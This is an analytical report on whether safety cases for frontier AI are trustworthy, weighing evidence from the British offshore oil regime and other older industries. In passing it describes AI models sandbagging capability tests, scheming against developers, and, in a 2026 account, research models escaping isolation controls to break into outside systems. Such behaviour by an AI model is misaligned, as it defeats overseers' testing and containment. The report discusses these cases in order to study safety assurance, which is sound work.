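# How far to trust safety cases for frontier AI, given the evidence from older industries

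## What a safety case is and why AI developers are adopting it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or sell a product, and other people then read it and decide. Operators in nuclear power, offshore oil, rail and defence have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers have proposed them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and several developers have written them into their safety policies. An assurance case has the same form but may concern another property, such as security.

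*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a safety case. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a maximum yearly chance of a disaster. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets out the conditions the safety case covers, including who can use the system and with which safeguards.

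A safety case needs an argument as well as test results. Even a developer that has followed every standard and run the best tests available must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so readers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

### A small example

Suppose a company wants to offer a new language model to anyone with a free online account. Its safety team sets out its safety case in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation that breaks a top claim into smaller claims and uses an argument to link each one to evidence. The table adapts a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who count a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

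| | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model, on public offer with its current safeguards, does not pose an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. | A model without the capabilities that a catastrophe requires cannot cause one, even if it tries. | The two sub-claims below |
| Sub-claim on red lines | Every foreseeable route to catastrophe requires at least one capability on a list of "red lines". | Specialists who searched for such routes systematically will have found the ones that matter. | A report on how the team identified risks, with outside verification; the results of an expert consultation on where the lines should lie |
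| Sub-claim on capability | The model crosses none of the red lines, and a year of expected improvements will not carry it across one. | A model with a dangerous capability would have shown it under thorough testing. | Test results and the scripts that produced them; a report from outside testers who tried to draw out harmful behaviour; a forecast of later gains in capability |

This is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. The top claim needs both sub-claims, because a model can stay below every red line and still be dangerous if the lines are badly chosen, and even well-chosen lines are no evidence of safety until someone tests the model against them. The choice of red lines depends on expert judgement, while the capability claim depends on measurement.

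The forecast matters because a released model becomes more capable as users find better prompts and developers build software around it. In the original sketch, the developer allows a margin for a year of such gains and for some further training. Once that margin is used up, the safety case lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument may be wrong. One defeater for the example is that the model may have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test of its capabilities. The scores would still accurately record how the model performed, but sandbagging would weaken the argument in the last row, because a model that hides a capability does not show it under testing, however thorough. The safety team can look for evidence against sandbagging, add safeguards that do not depend on the test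 scores, or leave the defeater on the record as a reason for lower confidence. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only as an illustration, and do not claim that a safety case along these lines would be sound even for near-term systems.

Many engineers prefer to draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a notation for drawing safety arguments that shows goals, strategies, context and evidence. In the example, the top claim would be a goal, the appeal to inability would be a strategy, the public offering would be the context, and the test reports would be the evidence at the bottom.

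### The document, the work and the regime

People use "safety case" loosely for three things. One is the document, like the miniature example in the table above. Another is the work of building and reviewing it, much of which should happen before anyone writes a top claim. That work includes hazard analysis (a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm), testing, design changes and later revision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that in established practice a safety case starts with the development of a system and ends only when the operator takes the system out of service. It uses the safety engineers' term "paper safety" for a document without that work behind it, a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers had already decided.

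The last is a safety case regime, the rules that require an operator to produce a safety case and get a regulator to accept it before work goes ahead. Besides the document itself, a regime includes inspectors, the power to refuse permission, and penalties.

AI developers have so far adopted the safety case document and parts of the work behind it, with approval inside the company. Under Google DeepMind's (2025) procedure for models that could pose severe risks, a corporate governance body reviews the safety case and must approve it before general release. This review can stop a release, and a company may apply it strictly, but it is not a regime like the one in nuclear power, where a body outside the company can refuse approval. Findings about the nuclear regime therefore can't be assumed to apply to a company's internal review just because both use a document called a safety case.

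### Four meanings of "safety cases work"

The claim that safety cases work can mean four different things:

- The argument is correct. The model in the example really is as safe as the top claim states, and for the reasons given.
- Building the safety case exposes flaws. While gathering evidence on capability, for instance, the team discovers that nobody tested the model with access to the internet.
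- The safety case helps a decision-maker judge. A board that reads it approves safe systems and turns down unsafe ones more reliably than it would with the same test results and no argument.
- The regime reduces accidents. An industry under safety case rules suffers less harm than it would have suffered under other rules.

Each of these needs its own evidence. A team may find and fix ten flaws while building its safety case but still miss the sandbagging, which leaves the argument wrong. A team can also write a correct safety case for a harmless model and learn nothing by writing it.

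A clear layout makes a sound argument easier to follow, and it may do the same for an unsound one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who warn that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and hard to review. A board member's report that a safety case was useful does not show that it improved their judgement. To test whether it did, someone has to know independently which systems were unsafe and count how many of them the readers caught.

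Accident figures are no better a guide to whether a given argument is correct. If the model in the example were a thousand times more dangerous than the stated limit, its chance of causing the catastrophe would be one in ten thousand per year, so an uneventful first year on the market would be almost no evidence that the argument was sound. A fall in accidents across an industry doesn't show that the safety cases were good either, because the inspectors or the penalties may have caused it.

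This report distinguishes outcome evidence, which concerns whether safety cases reduce accidents or harm, from mechanism evidence, which concerns whether they do an intermediate job, such as exposing flaws or helping reviewers make judgments. Whether the argument in a particular safety case is correct counts as neither, because a reviewer who finds one argument sound learns little about the method in general.

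The literature on AI safety cases does not always separate these kinds of evidence. Buhl and colleagues report in one sentence that there is little empirical evidence for the efficacy of safety cases, that the nature of risk makes such evidence difficult to produce, that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, and that they are recognised best practice in the United Kingdom. These claims are compatible, but the practitioners' opinion does not replace the missing empirical evidence. An engineer can see whether writing a safety case turned up a fault in her own project, so her opinion is modest mechanism evidence, but she is poorly placed to know how many accidents her industry would have had without safety cases.

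### How the idea reached AI

The United Kingdom formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally proved a system safe by following set rules for its design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case instead required the company to explain why its own installation was safe, by whatever methods suited it. The practice later spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and self-driving cars.

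Much of its appeal for AI comes from that flexibility. Frontier models have no settled design rules, and any that a regulator wrote would soon be out of date. Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer who has to justify an outcome can change methods as the technology changes. They also expect that spelling out the argument will make its weak points easier for the developer's own staff and outsiders to spot.

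In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues made one of the first detailed proposals for AI safety cases. They divided the possible arguments into four categories, beginning with total inability to cause a catastrophe. Inability is the natural argument for a weak model, but it stops being available as models improve. Buhl and colleagues suggest that for more dangerous systems, a developer would have to argue that its safeguards hold, or that the model will not use the capabilities it has. They concede that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. Both groups cited the use of safety cases in other industries as a reason to try them in AI, so the record of those industries bears directly on the proposal. Also in 2024, the body now called the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme, and its researchers later published templates.

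Developers brought the idea into their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they test for across all their frontier models and what they will do on finding them. A safety case, by contrast, concerns one system. Feakins and colleagues cite Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having included safety cases in their frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, applies the requirement to models that reach a critical capability level, the point at which a model without further safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company then assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, "informed by a supplemental safety case". If a model falls below all the levels that the company tracks, the company deems its risk acceptable based on the capability assessment. The formal requirement thus starts roughly where the inability argument in the example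 stops applying, although Google DeepMind has also published an inability case of its own.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 assessment with advisers from 30 countries, described current adoption of safety cases as limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested. It counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks and noted that several leading developers referred to safety cases in theirs. It also cited an analysis by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, which found that few of 20 organisations systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world results. Without such checks, developers will not produce outcome evidence, however many safety cases they write.

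OpenAI moved closer to the idea in 2026, a year in which its containment failed. In July, one of its research models escaped the company's isolation controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). On 20 September, another agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a network flaw, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

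During that halt, on 28 September, the company published guidelines for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star we are building towards". The company acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines include a written dissent and a veto for each senior reviewer.

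Using training as the decision point departs from the 2024 proposals, which dealt mainly with public release. Both of the 2026 escapes happened before any release. In November OpenAI described a safety review of the model and its safeguards that a model must pass before it moves from isolated research to use by staff, and again before it is released to the public.

The company then proposed that its competitors accept a similar burden of proof. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published on 1 December, developers would agree on capability thresholds and would have to show at each one that adequate safeguards were in place before going further. OpenAI left open where the first threshold should lie and what a developer would have to show to pass it.

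## What decades of use in older industries have and have not shown

Most of the public evidence on the outcomes of safety case regimes comes from British offshore oil and gas. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992. The regulations required each operator to send a safety case for every installation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Each safety case had to show that the operator had cut, or would cut, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

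Although the reform has a clear start date, its effect is hard to isolate because much else changed in the same years. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE. Regulations made in 1989 required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, and companies voluntarily modified their platforms after the disaster. New rules on fire and explosion followed in 1995. Any of these changes could have made the industry safer even without safety cases.

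### The regulator's own evaluation

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimates the effect on risk at 13 installations, which had about 8% of the offshore workforce and whose safety cases contained enough figures for a comparison. For each, the operator had calculated a worker's yearly chance of being killed before and after the improvements planned in the safety case. HSE combined these figures with the number of people exposed. Expected deaths across the 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or about 70%.

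These are predicted deaths, and the lower figure assumes that the operators would finish all the planned work. The operators and their contractors did the calculations while trying to get their safety cases accepted. HSE argued that many of the uncertainties cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is reasonable for errors that inflate both figures alike, but not if the analysts missed a hazard or overestimated how much a modification would reduce the risk.

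The reduction was also uneven. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of it, and their owners were already rebuilding them, partly for commercial reasons. One small installation showed no reduction. HSE cautioned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause of the reduction and that nobody had tested whether the 13 installations were representative.

A 1996 article by an HSE author was less cautious. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* cited the evaluation as estimating that risk had fallen by about 70% "through the safety case regime". It also put the industry's cost of carrying out all of Cullen's recommendations at £2.3–2.6 billion, around 80% of it for hardware. If the platforms did become safer, much of the improvement may have come from new valves and fire protection, only some of which were installed because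 a safety case had identified the need for them.

HSE's review records are better evidence, though they show how reviews affected operators' work rather than whether accidents fell. When HSE's assessors found a problem in a safety case, they sent the operator an "issue note". By the end of March 1995 they had sent 588 notes at the two most serious levels. HSE analysed the responses for a limited number of safety cases. In those cases, about 10% of the notes led to tangible improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems. Another 45% led operators to clarify their arguments, and the remaining 45% led them to supply more information.

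Some of the resulting changes were substantial. After HSE raised the possibility of a catastrophic mooring failure on a floating platform, the operator replaced six mooring lines. Another company agreed to add heat protection to the routes its crew would take to the lifeboats in a fire. After failing to show that the risks to the crew of a drilling rig were tolerable, the rig's owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in the United Kingdom. Such changes cost from about £10,000 to about £8 million.

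These cases show review leading to improvement, which an accident trend never does. HSE added that operators probably analysed their hazards more carefully because they knew an inspector would read the result, but it could not measure this effect. However, the notes record only the problems that assessors found, and nobody knows how many the assessors missed. The notes therefore give no detection rate, which is the share of unsafe systems or flawed safety cases that a review catches.

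### Leaks since 1992

Major accidents are too rare to show a trend, so researchers count leaks of oil and gas (hydrocarbon releases), like the one that started the Piper Alpha disaster. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, reports 4,294 releases in British waters from 1992 to 2012, 192 of them major. Major releases fell from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12.

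To find out whether the fall was more than a change in the mix of installations, the three economists fitted a regression to the releases from 1995 to 2011. They adjusted for the number of installations and for their type, age, location and water depth. Releases fell by 3.2% a year on this estimate, which compounds to about 41% over the period. (The paper also gives a total fall of 21%, but this appears to misread a coefficient of −0.209, which is a change in the number of releases and not a percentage.)

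The downward trend is fairly well supported, but its link to safety cases is not. The counts start in 1992, the year of the regulations, and every installation came under the new rules, so there is no earlier period or separate group of installations for comparison. The regression has no variable for the regulations themselves. Acheampong and colleagues took a negative trend over time as a sign that the regime was working, but anything else that changed steadily over those 17 years would produce the same result. When they added the price of oil to the model, the trend was no longer statistically significant.

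Most of the decline also came more than a decade after the regulations took effect, which weakens the case that they reduced leaks. In the version of the model that estimates each year separately, the leak rate stays within 10% of its 1995 level until 2005. It is 26% lower in 2006 and about 40% lower from 2008 to 2010. The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, but this does not fit the counts in the same paper and is probably an error.

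A slow effect is possible, and managers told HSE's researchers in 1995 that they expected better safety management to bring results in the long term. But other programmes match the timing at least as well. In the early 2000s HSE and the industry ran a joint campaign against leaks, and HSE's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* describes inspectors singling out the worst-performing installations. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* mentions official targets for reducing major and significant releases. NS Energy reported that the members of an industry safety body agreed in 2010 to aim to halve reportable leaks within three years.

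Changes in reporting make the counts even harder to interpret. HSE suspected that a surge in minor releases around 2000 came from better reporting. If so, the figures rose because companies were reporting more honestly or more carefully. Major and significant releases are harder to overlook, so their trend is more reliable.

Later figures are mostly lower, but they have not fallen every year. Energy Voice (2020) reported 126 releases in 2019, up from around 100 the year before. *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from the industry's trade body, OEUK, lists no major releases in 2024 or 2025, while significant releases fell from 27 to 19. These are raw counts, and fewer leaks are to be expected because the industry has shrunk since production peaked in 1999.

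### Comparisons with other countries and industries

Comparing countries could in principle supply the control group that Britain lacks. The United Kingdom, Australia and Norway use safety cases offshore, while the United States relies on a mixture of detailed rules and performance requirements. *Regulatory approaches* (2017), which compares the two systems, notes that both require companies to identify hazards, assess risks and control changes to their plant. They differ mainly in the paperwork and in how the regulator reviews it, so even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of those differences and not of the safety work that both require.

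Physical conditions could easily outweigh a difference of that size. In the British leak data, installations in more than 100 metres of water had 70% more releases than those in shallower water, even after adjustment for age, type and location. Two countries with identical rules could therefore have very different leak records if their platforms stand at different depths. The studies that Acheampong and colleagues review do not solve this problem, since they mostly compare platforms within the Gulf of Mexico or within Norwegian waters.

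*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), an expert review from the US National Academies, reached a similar conclusion about regulation in general. It found that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking.

Commercial aviation shows that an industry can do well without safety cases. Its software has an excellent safety record, and developers usually certify that software under DO-178C, a standard that requires them to meet a long list of objectives but does not ask for an explicit safety argument. This record is unconvincing evidence that DO-178C makes software safe, according to *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (Graydon and Holloway, 2015), a report for NASA on a workshop about software safety standards. Careful developers might build safe software and also comply with the standard,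 in which case their care would explain both. Several workshop participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. The same objection applies to any industry that credits its good record to safety cases.

### Why accident records cannot settle the question

To see how much data a proper test would need, suppose an industry has had one major accident every 20 years on average, and a new safety case regime halves that rate. The regulator wants a test with at most a 5% chance of falsely indicating an improvement if the regime has done nothing, and at least an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if the regime has halved the rate.

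If accidents happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Over 420 years the industry would expect 21 accidents at the old rate and 10.5 at the new one. The regulator announces an improvement if it counts 13 or fewer. The chance of that is 4.3% at the old rate, which meets the first requirement, and 82.5% at the new rate, which meets the second. A cut-off of 12 would shorten the wait to about 390 years, the minimum that meets both requirements.

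The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the regulator knows the old accident rate exactly. A regulator that has to estimate that rate from past accidents needs roughly 700 years of records from before the reform and another 700 from after it. Pooling records from 21 countries with similar industries would provide 420 years of experience in 20 years. In practice, though, the industries would differ in their equipment and reporting, and many countries would introduce other reforms after the same disasters.

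A larger effect would take less time to detect. Before the British regulations came in, HSE's economists predicted that hardware improvements would cut the risk of a major disaster by 90% within three years. Detecting a reduction of that size in the hypothetical industry would take about 95 years.

Leaks are common enough to avoid this problem. With about 200 a year, a sudden halving would be obvious within a year. But it is hard to establish what caused a change, and more years of data do not solve this when several reforms overlap. Leaks are also only a proxy for major accidents, because a regime might reduce small leaks without changing the chance of another Piper Alpha.

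### What reviewers and practitioners conclude

Researchers who have looked for better evidence have found little. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015), a report for NASA, presents twelve examples of assurance cases from a range of fields. Such examples establish that organisations can use the method for many kinds of system, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

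*Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), by the same authors, lists seven claims from the literature about how the method succeeds, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information more effectively and offer an efficient route to certification. The list does not explicitly include preventing accidents. One claim is that assurance cases are "successful where suitable", which is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always blame a failure on an unsuitable project.

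In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins pointed out that the 2017 report rests entirely on published literature and on what interviewees said about their own work, and that the literature contains very little systematic empirical research. They judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. All three worked in the field, at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They warned that the safety case community "risks a crisis of legitimacy" unless it produces trustworthy evidence that the method works and is worth its cost.

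Habli and his co-authors also thought that researchers had been asking the question badly. A safety case always affects a project, if only by using money and staff time that could have gone to other safety work, so the useful comparison is with a rival method. They sketched a study of aircraft software comparing a safety case drawn in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the ordinary documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first check whether the engineers better understood how software failures contribute to hazards, and then count the safety events that software caused over five years of operation. They accepted that such a study would be expensive. A company is unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice so that researchers can compare the results.

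Graydon and Holloway believed that researchers could assess safety standards if they first decided what a standard is for. Their workshop produced several possible answers. A standard might limit the uncertainty about whether a system is safe, stop developers from making particular mistakes, teach good practice, or keep incompetent firms out. It might also work by giving the certifier leverage, since a developer who needs a signature will agree to a safer design. In that case, Graydon and Holloway observe, the standard need not distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones well, as long as the assessors can. HSE's issue notes fit this last explanation well, and it implies that the benefit could vanish if a company copied the document but had no assessor with the power to refuse approval.

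Practitioners are much more positive than the reviewers. HSE's external researchers surveyed 21 companies and found general support for the regulations among managers, though only nine companies said the rules had directly influenced their safety management systems. Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people to interviews, and nine accepted. Seven of the nine said safety cases helped developers and assessors communicate, and three said writing one made a team think more rigorously. Some also worried that a manufacturer could leave out whatever did not suit its argument. These opinions are weak evidence of benefit,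 because people who have spent years on a method tend to value it, those who value it are more likely to accept an interview, and none of them saw the same project done another way. The offshore workers' confidence is even weaker evidence, because almost a quarter of them thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it. Even specialists lack an agreed way to check their impressions. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed practitioners about how they decide whether to believe a finished assurance case, because many methods exist for this and little is known about their use.

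### Grading the evidence

The evidence differs considerably across the four meanings of "safety cases work". The grades below exclude experiments on single practices, such as particular ways of reviewing an argument.

| What "work" means | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is correct | Unknown | Nobody has checked a representative sample of accepted safety cases to see how many were right. Some were badly wrong, as the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 revealed. |
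| Building the safety case exposes flaws | Modest | Engineers and managers report finding gaps in their own projects. No study separates the effect of writing the argument from that of the hazard analysis beneath it. |
| The safety case helps a decision-maker judge | Weak | HSE's assessors found real problems and got operators to fix them. Nobody knows what they missed, or whether they would have done as well with the same technical evidence and no argument. |
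| The regime reduces accidents | Very weak | The 70% fall in risk is a prediction. The fall in leaks has no earlier baseline or comparison group, and it came mostly after 2005. |

A grade of "very weak" means that the studies could not have distinguished a good regime from a useless one. Suppose the hypothetical industry has no major accidents in the 30 years after its reform, which is about how long the British rules have been fully in force. The chance of this is 22% even if the regime has achieved nothing, so even this perfect record is not statistically significant at the 5% level. If the regime has halved the accident rate, the chance is 47%. The record should therefore roughly double a reader's odds that the regime has halved the rate rather than achieved nothing. As the National Academies put it, effectiveness is inherently hard to assess when a rule exists to prevent failures that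 are "rare to begin with".

A study's failure to find an effect is informative only if the study had a good chance of detecting one. The leak data come closer to that standard. If the regime had kept reducing leaks from the start, the yearly estimates should show a clear decline between 1995 and 2005, but they show almost none. This is evidence against a large, continuing effect on leaks in that decade. Leaks could still have fallen earlier, because companies began acting on Cullen's recommendations before the regulations came into force and before the period the regression covers.

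The accident record also has too little statistical power to rule out that safety cases did harm. HSE estimated that the safety case regulations alone cost the offshore industry £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995. If spending that money on inspections or better equipment would have saved more lives, the regime left workers less safe than they could have been, and the accident record would look much the same as if it had not.

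## The view that AI developers should write safety cases now despite the thin evidence

Buhl and colleagues, among the best-known supporters of AI safety cases, acknowledge the lack of empirical evidence for the method and don't claim that older industries have proved it. They still advise developers to start writing and sharing safety cases now, because the methods will improve only with practice. They also advise decision-makers not to rely on the results until the methods are more robust. They warn that using safety cases "may be inadvisable" if methods and review do not improve, because people could put too much trust in unreliable conclusions.

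Their reasons for starting anyway concern who should have to prove what, how fast AI changes, and the effects of putting an argument in writing.

### The burden of proof

A developer knows more about its own model than any regulator does, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no say in the release. Supporters conclude that when nobody can tell whether a powerful model is safe, the developer should hold it back by default and should have to justify any decision to release it.

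One objection is that nobody yet knows how to write an adequate safety case for a very dangerous model. Buhl and colleagues reply that, if this is true, nobody should deploy such a model. They accept that a system could in theory be safe for reasons that are hard to write down, but they find it difficult to imagine a real example.

Earlier proposals asked developers for proof of safety, but in vague terms. Clymer and colleagues cite a Californian bill that called for a "positive safety determination" without saying what evidence would be enough. Their own framework is more specific, requiring the developer to name the outcomes it must prevent, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers, and argue that each is unlikely.

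How much a safety case must prove depends on the level of risk that counts as acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period as an example threshold. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses one in ten million per year. For a model deployed for one year, the first limit is 10,000 times looser. Both figures are only illustrations, but they show how little a developer might have to prove if it could choose its own limit.

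Developers can also bear the burden of proof without writing a safety case. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine works and is acceptably safe before they can sell it, and they do this mainly through clinical trials. The burden-of-proof argument is a good reason to make AI developers justify their releases, but supporters need other arguments to show that they should do so with a safety case.

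### Keeping up with the technology

Suppose a regulator bans the release of any model that scores above a set mark on a test of hacking skill. The rule makes sense while developers can argue that their models are too weak to do serious damage. Clymer and colleagues expect developers of stronger models to turn to other arguments:

- **Control:** the model could cause a catastrophe if left unrestricted, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it.
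- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

The hacking rule doesn't take any of these into account. It would ban a model that was skilled at hacking even if the developer had contained it well, and it would allow a model that was dangerous in a way the test did not measure. Under a goal-based requirement, the regulator can keep the same limit on risk while the developer changes its argument for having met that limit.

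Besides the lack of settled design rules, Buhl and colleagues point out that the industry consists of a few rich companies that can afford the extra work. They compare safety cases with fixed rules using the literature on safety cases and regulation, not data about harm. They also list advantages of fixed rules, which are usually public and clear-cut, cost less to comply with, and allow more consistent enforcement.

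Flexibility also shifts the hardest work from writing rules to reviewing arguments. A regulator that knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to judge an unfamiliar argument from people who understand the system better. Buhl and colleagues therefore leave open whether safety cases are easier or harder to game than rules.

They suggest that regulators set rules for well-understood risks and use safety cases at the frontier, where no one yet knows what the rules should be. Regulators could then turn the best practices they find into rules for later systems of similar capability. Clymer and colleagues likewise recommend hard standards where these are appropriate.

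### Exposing assumptions

When a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities and concludes from the results that it is safe, it is already making an inability argument, as researchers at AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, point out. A safety case makes the company write that argument out. In the version that Clymer and colleagues give, it needs six claims:

- A red team, meaning specialists who look for ways to cause harm, has identified the strategies that users or the model might pursue.
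- A model that fails the test tasks could not carry out those strategies.
- The model fails the tasks even after the developer has trained it to succeed at them.
- This training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will remain incapable throughout its deployment, even as people modify it.
- The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies compared with the users and models it stands in for.

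Test scores are evidence mainly about the third claim. Clymer and colleagues single out the last claim as potentially difficult, because a red team is unlikely to find the best software to build around a model. A developer that had only test scores might overlook this problem, but one that noticed it could track progress in such software and reassess the model when the software improves.

Company safety frameworks contain similar gaps. By late 2024, 16 companies had committed to publishing these frameworks. A framework may promise extra safeguards above a capability threshold, but a safety case also has to explain why models below the threshold are safe enough. In a 2025 AISI paper, *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues argue that safety cases can support companies' commitments and help demonstrate safety to decision-makers.

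A safety case can also be useful after a model is released. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a team responding to a newly published jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. If the safety case had anticipated such an attack, the team could look up the developer's assumptions and decide whether the existing safeguards were still sufficient.

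A trial from August 2026 offers some support for the idea that this kind of analysis changes the system as well as the paperwork. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagined a robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They studied the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' or users' intentions. They built a safety case and added checks on whether its simplifications were accurate enough and whether it agreed with outside knowledge. These analyses led them to revise both the system and the argument. One problem they examined was code already in shipped products, which the company would still have to deal with after it stopped using the agent.

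This is weak evidence, because the company was fictional and the team that developed the method also judged it. Much of the benefit may also have come from the extra checks, which the team valued because ordinary safety cases might not reveal the same problems.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that the original argument assumes the people who create a good safety case understand the system. In the past, they write, a good safety case was sufficient evidence of this, but the inference is less secure when developers work under time pressure and AI can generate a coherent document for them. Writing a safety case exposes an assumption only if somebody has to think about it, and an engineer who approves a generated one may never do so. They propose testing the decision-maker's own understanding, for example by asking for explanations and predictions. They have designed such tests but not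 yet tried them on anyone.

### Giving outsiders something to attack

Researchers disagree widely about how likely severe AI risks are and which safety methods work. In a 2024 post for AISI, Geoffrey Irving treats this disagreement as a reason to publish draft safety cases early, so that other researchers can criticise and improve them. He also argues that detail helps critics. A company that merely asserts that it can contain its model gives them little to examine. If it publishes the conditions of its red-team exercise, a critic can object that the red team had only one attempt at each attack when a real model might have thousands.

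To formalize the criticism, Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. A risk case is a form of counter-case, a structured argument that the system has not been shown to be safe. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines contain a version of this idea. Under the guidelines, a different team member writes the dissent and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. Auditors are to have enough access to check the safety case's claims.

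However, outsiders can criticize a safety case only if they can read it. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues think safety cases are currently most useful for decisions inside companies, though they can imagine companies sharing and publishing them later. Buhl and colleagues (2024) concede that a safety case may be partly secret, and so long and technical that third parties struggle to assess it. A short public list of capability thresholds could therefore receive more outside scrutiny than a confidential safety case. Barrett and colleagues found that a company building on a frontier model would also benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently make these available.

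### The comparison with other methods

Supporters can also argue that the lack of outcome evidence for safety cases is no reason to prefer the alternatives. A developer that does not use a safety case to decide whether to release a model will use something else, such as a checklist of good practices, a set of capability thresholds, or whatever tests it chooses to run. None of these has a record of preventing AI catastrophes, because no catastrophe of the kind they are meant to prevent has yet happened.

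The older industries offer little help in choosing between methods, because major accidents are too rare to show which rules work best. Methods are easier to compare when harms are frequent, as in surgery, where researchers have tested whether checklists reduce patient deaths, with mixed results. But a checklist that helps with a familiar operation may not help with a new kind of AI system, because nobody knows what a checklist for such a system should include.

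The alternatives also overlap with safety cases. A company that relies on capability thresholds would use the same test results in a safety case, so it is choosing whether to add an explicit argument to those results.

Adding the argument takes time that could be spent on testing. Suppose ten specialists spend three months on a safety case and discover one serious flaw that the tests had missed. If another three months of testing would have found two such flaws, the company would have done better without the safety case. A persuasive document can also give a board false assurance, especially if the people who wrote it want the release to go ahead.

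Anyone who rejects safety cases only because the evidence for them is thin should therefore be equally doubtful of the alternatives, whose evidence is just as thin. But this comparison does not show that safety cases are worth their cost. When several methods have equally poor evidence, the cheapest has an advantage, and safety cases are rarely the cheapest. The comparison also does not show that a board can safely rely on a safety case, since every available method may be unreliable.

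The advice to write safety cases now and rely on them later makes most sense if companies give more weight to a failed argument than to one that appears to succeed. If the argument fails, the developer has not met its burden of proof and has a good reason to hold the model back. Nobody knows how often reviewers miss a fatal flaw, so an argument that appears to succeed is a weaker reason to approve the model.

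### Safety cases as a guide to research

Some supporters make a more modest claim, which holds even if nobody can produce a convincing safety case soon. AISI's 2024 post proposes sketches of safety cases for models much more advanced than today's. Each sketch sets out the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need. The post recommends starting this work "significantly ahead" of when full safety cases become possible, so that researchers can find out what is missing.

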